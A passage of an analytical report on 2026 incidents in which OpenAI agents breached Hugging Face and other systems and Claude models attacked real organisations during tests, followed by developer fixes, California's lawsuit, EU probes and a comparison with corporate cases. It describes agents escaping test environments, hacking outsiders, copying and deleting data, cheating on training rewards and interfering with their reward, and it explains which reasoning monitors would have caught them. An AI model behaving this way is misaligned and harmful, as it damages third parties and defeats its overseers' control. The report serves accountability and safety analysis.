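Part of the harm fell on Hugging Face, where the agents obtained some private data and gained access to several internal systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also reached a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and a user's account on another service. OpenAI was harmed too, because its agents compromised part of its research network and it had to quarantine the model mainly responsible and delay training. OpenAI says the attack did not affect its customers' data.

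#### Missed warnings

OpenAI had warnings and didn't connect them. One of its teams noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't know what this meant. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI didn't find that its agents were responsible until 20 July, and it said so publicly a day later.

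OpenAI already had a system that monitored agents' written reasoning, but had not switched it on for this test. OpenAI later estimated that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The agents also ran without the instructions and filters that OpenAI uses in its public products. In a later trial based on the same test, those protections made attempts to compromise systems over 100 times rarer.

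The evidence about motive is unusually good, because METR read or analysed about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. But its inquiry covered little more than the week of the attack and left out how OpenAI investigated and responded. OpenAI could also remove confidential material from the published report. METR says it stands by its conclusions, though while drafting them it took into account that harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators again.

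#### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. In July, it reported three cases in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems, and it found a fourth in August. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. In all four cases, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's setup had left the model connected.

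The models were trying to finish the exercise. Anthropic attributes their conduct to biased reasoning and recklessness. The models tended to read evidence in whatever way let them continue, and they kept going when this could cause harm. They acted alone, and the company found no attempts to hide what they had done.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and then entered a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target because their names were similar, then copied the company's user data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into other people's accounts but stopped when it identified the accounts as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after it tried to abandon the exercise and couldn't.

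Anthropic first described the incidents as mainly operational failures, because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. In September, it withdrew that explanation. When its researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 episode with stronger hints that the surroundings were real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. A model's stated reason is therefore weak evidence of why it acted, which also calls for some caution about the motives of OpenAI's agents.

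#### Was the training reward to blame?

Both developers think training rewarded some of this behaviour. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the attack, and that the run reinforced it. The company says only that this "may have contributed" to what the model did in July.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment that tested the idea. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training tasks that it could pass by cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment, attacked simulated outside companies and interfered with its own reward. Neither the model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. This is the most direct evidence that a faulty training objective can lead a model to harm outsiders.

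But it doesn't fully explain the real incidents. Anthropic looked for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single cause, and the reasoning had not become more common during training. The mistaken instructions and the open connection also contributed to the incidents.

#### What the developers changed

OpenAI changed both the objective and the controls. It is expanding training rewards for agents that recognise a broken task, ask for clarification or stop. It is also training agents to distrust instructions from other agents that have no authority to give them. It now requires monitoring of its stronger models' reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false.

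OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system detects worrying activity. Meeting it would be a large improvement on July, when the company took about a week to notice the Hugging Face breach, but the target doesn't cover activity that the monitors miss.

Anthropic had begun repairing its training before any of these incidents became public. In February 2026, it discarded three days of training after a model learned to exploit its rewards. In April, it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged over 10% of the tasks for faults. It admits that some bad tasks still got through, partly because reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

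After the incidents, Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests and added a monitor that blocks attempts to leave the test environment. It asked outside testers to isolate their systems, confirm that every task has a solution, and state what the model may and may not touch. The instruction should be "you should not access the internet" rather than "you do not have internet access", because the second may be false.

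Newer Claude models do better but still fail too often. When Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so we don't know what they would do in a real system. Anthropic suspects that the improvement came from better training tasks.

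#### California's suit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Attorney General Rob Bonta blamed a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) says that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. This is the standard complaint about an externality.

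OpenAI cites cheating, impossible tasks and a gap in its monitoring, which look more like a failure of objectives. Both accounts could be true. Better information and controls would correct a misjudgement, but not a decision to accept a danger that mostly threatened others.

The damage to OpenAI's own network suggests a misjudgement. OpenAI says it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every test that used tools. But monitoring also takes a lot of computing power, and Hugging Face had no say in whether OpenAI should save some by monitoring less. Evidence from inside the company could show whether cost affected OpenAI's choice of what to monitor.

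The state also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety, obstructed its investigation and discouraged employees from raising concerns. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), California says the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI reported these cases itself, and not all of them were attacks on outsiders.

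OpenAI replies that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI developer has found. It told the Associated Press that it had published detailed reports, including independent ones, and strengthened its safeguards. It also said it would keep working with the attorney general.

The penalties California requests are small. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI organisations, the total would be $400,000, roughly the amount METR used in free computing credits during its investigation. A court could count violations differently, but California's other requests matter more. It wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and it wants an order to change how the company works,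 which would use an outside remedy to impose internal controls.

#### The planned European investigations

The European Commission is planning formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, according to people cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The proceedings could begin in December 2026 or slip to January. The Commission says only that it has asked for information and is assessing the replies. Neither company immediately responded to Bloomberg's questions.

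The Commission wants to know whether the incidents affected European organisations. According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, it has also asked how the companies have since changed their risk assessments. The AI Act may not cover the incidents, because they happened in internal tests and the Act exempts some research before a product reaches the market. Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. The Act's maximum fine, 3% of yearly sales, is far higher than the penalties in California.

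### Which came first, and was either enough?

| Case | Main inside change | Outside pressure before it | Outside action after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wells Fargo | sales goals ended, October 2016 | press reports, Los Angeles suit, fines | hearings, asset cap, further penalties |
| Facebook's angry reactions | extra weight removed, September 2020 | public criticism | state suits, verdicts |
| GPT-4o update | withdrawn, April 2025 | complaints from users | suits by families and states |
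| ChatGPT and teenagers | new protections, from September 2025 | parents' suit, reports of deaths | further state suits |
| OpenAI's agents | new training rewards and controls, from July 2026 | Hugging Face's disclosure | California's subpoena and suit, EU inquiries |
| Anthropic's agents | training tasks repaired, from April 2026; tighter tests, from July | OpenAI's disclosure, for the tighter tests | EU inquiries |

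Legal pressure clearly preceded the main repair at Wells Fargo and the new protections for teenagers on ChatGPT. In the other cases, the companies made their first changes before any court or regulator penalised them for the conduct, though they may still have expected trouble. California announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August 2026, the same month OpenAI published most of its plans, and the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of 15 states that demanded answers from the company. The dates alone therefore can't rule out that the threat of legal action influenced companies before anyone filed a suit.

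Companies moved fastest when the fault also hurt them. ChatGPT's flattery made it a worse product, and runaway agents damaged OpenAI's own systems and spoiled its test. Wells Fargo was slower, perhaps because the inflated sales count looked like success to its managers and investors.

At Wells Fargo, ending the sales goals earlier would probably have prevented most of the false accounts without any fine. The bank had the authority to end them for years but didn't. Fines with the goals still in place would probably have led to more dismissals and better-hidden misconduct. The bank needed the new pay scheme to stop the behaviour, and outside pressure to make it adopt it.

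Redesigning feeds and chatbots was enough when it cost the company little, as with the angry reactions and the April update. It is less likely to be enough when users or advertisers pay for the harmful feature. Damages could change that, but the verdicts are too recent to show whether they have. Damages could also push companies towards features that look protective in court, as giving credit for compliance programmes can.

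Better containment probably would have stopped the AI agents' attacks. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended, and OpenAI already had a monitor that could have raised the alarm in time. A fine would not have stopped the agents during the attacks, since none of them was trying to save its developer money. Internal controls alone might have been enough for these particular attacks.

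But both developers tightened those controls after the damage. Liability might have led them to act sooner, if they had expected to pay for harm to companies like Hugging Face and had foreseen the attack. It is hard to say how much difference liability would have made. The delays to OpenAI's research may have cost it more than any damages Hugging Face could claim, and the prospect of such delays had not led it to switch on the monitor.
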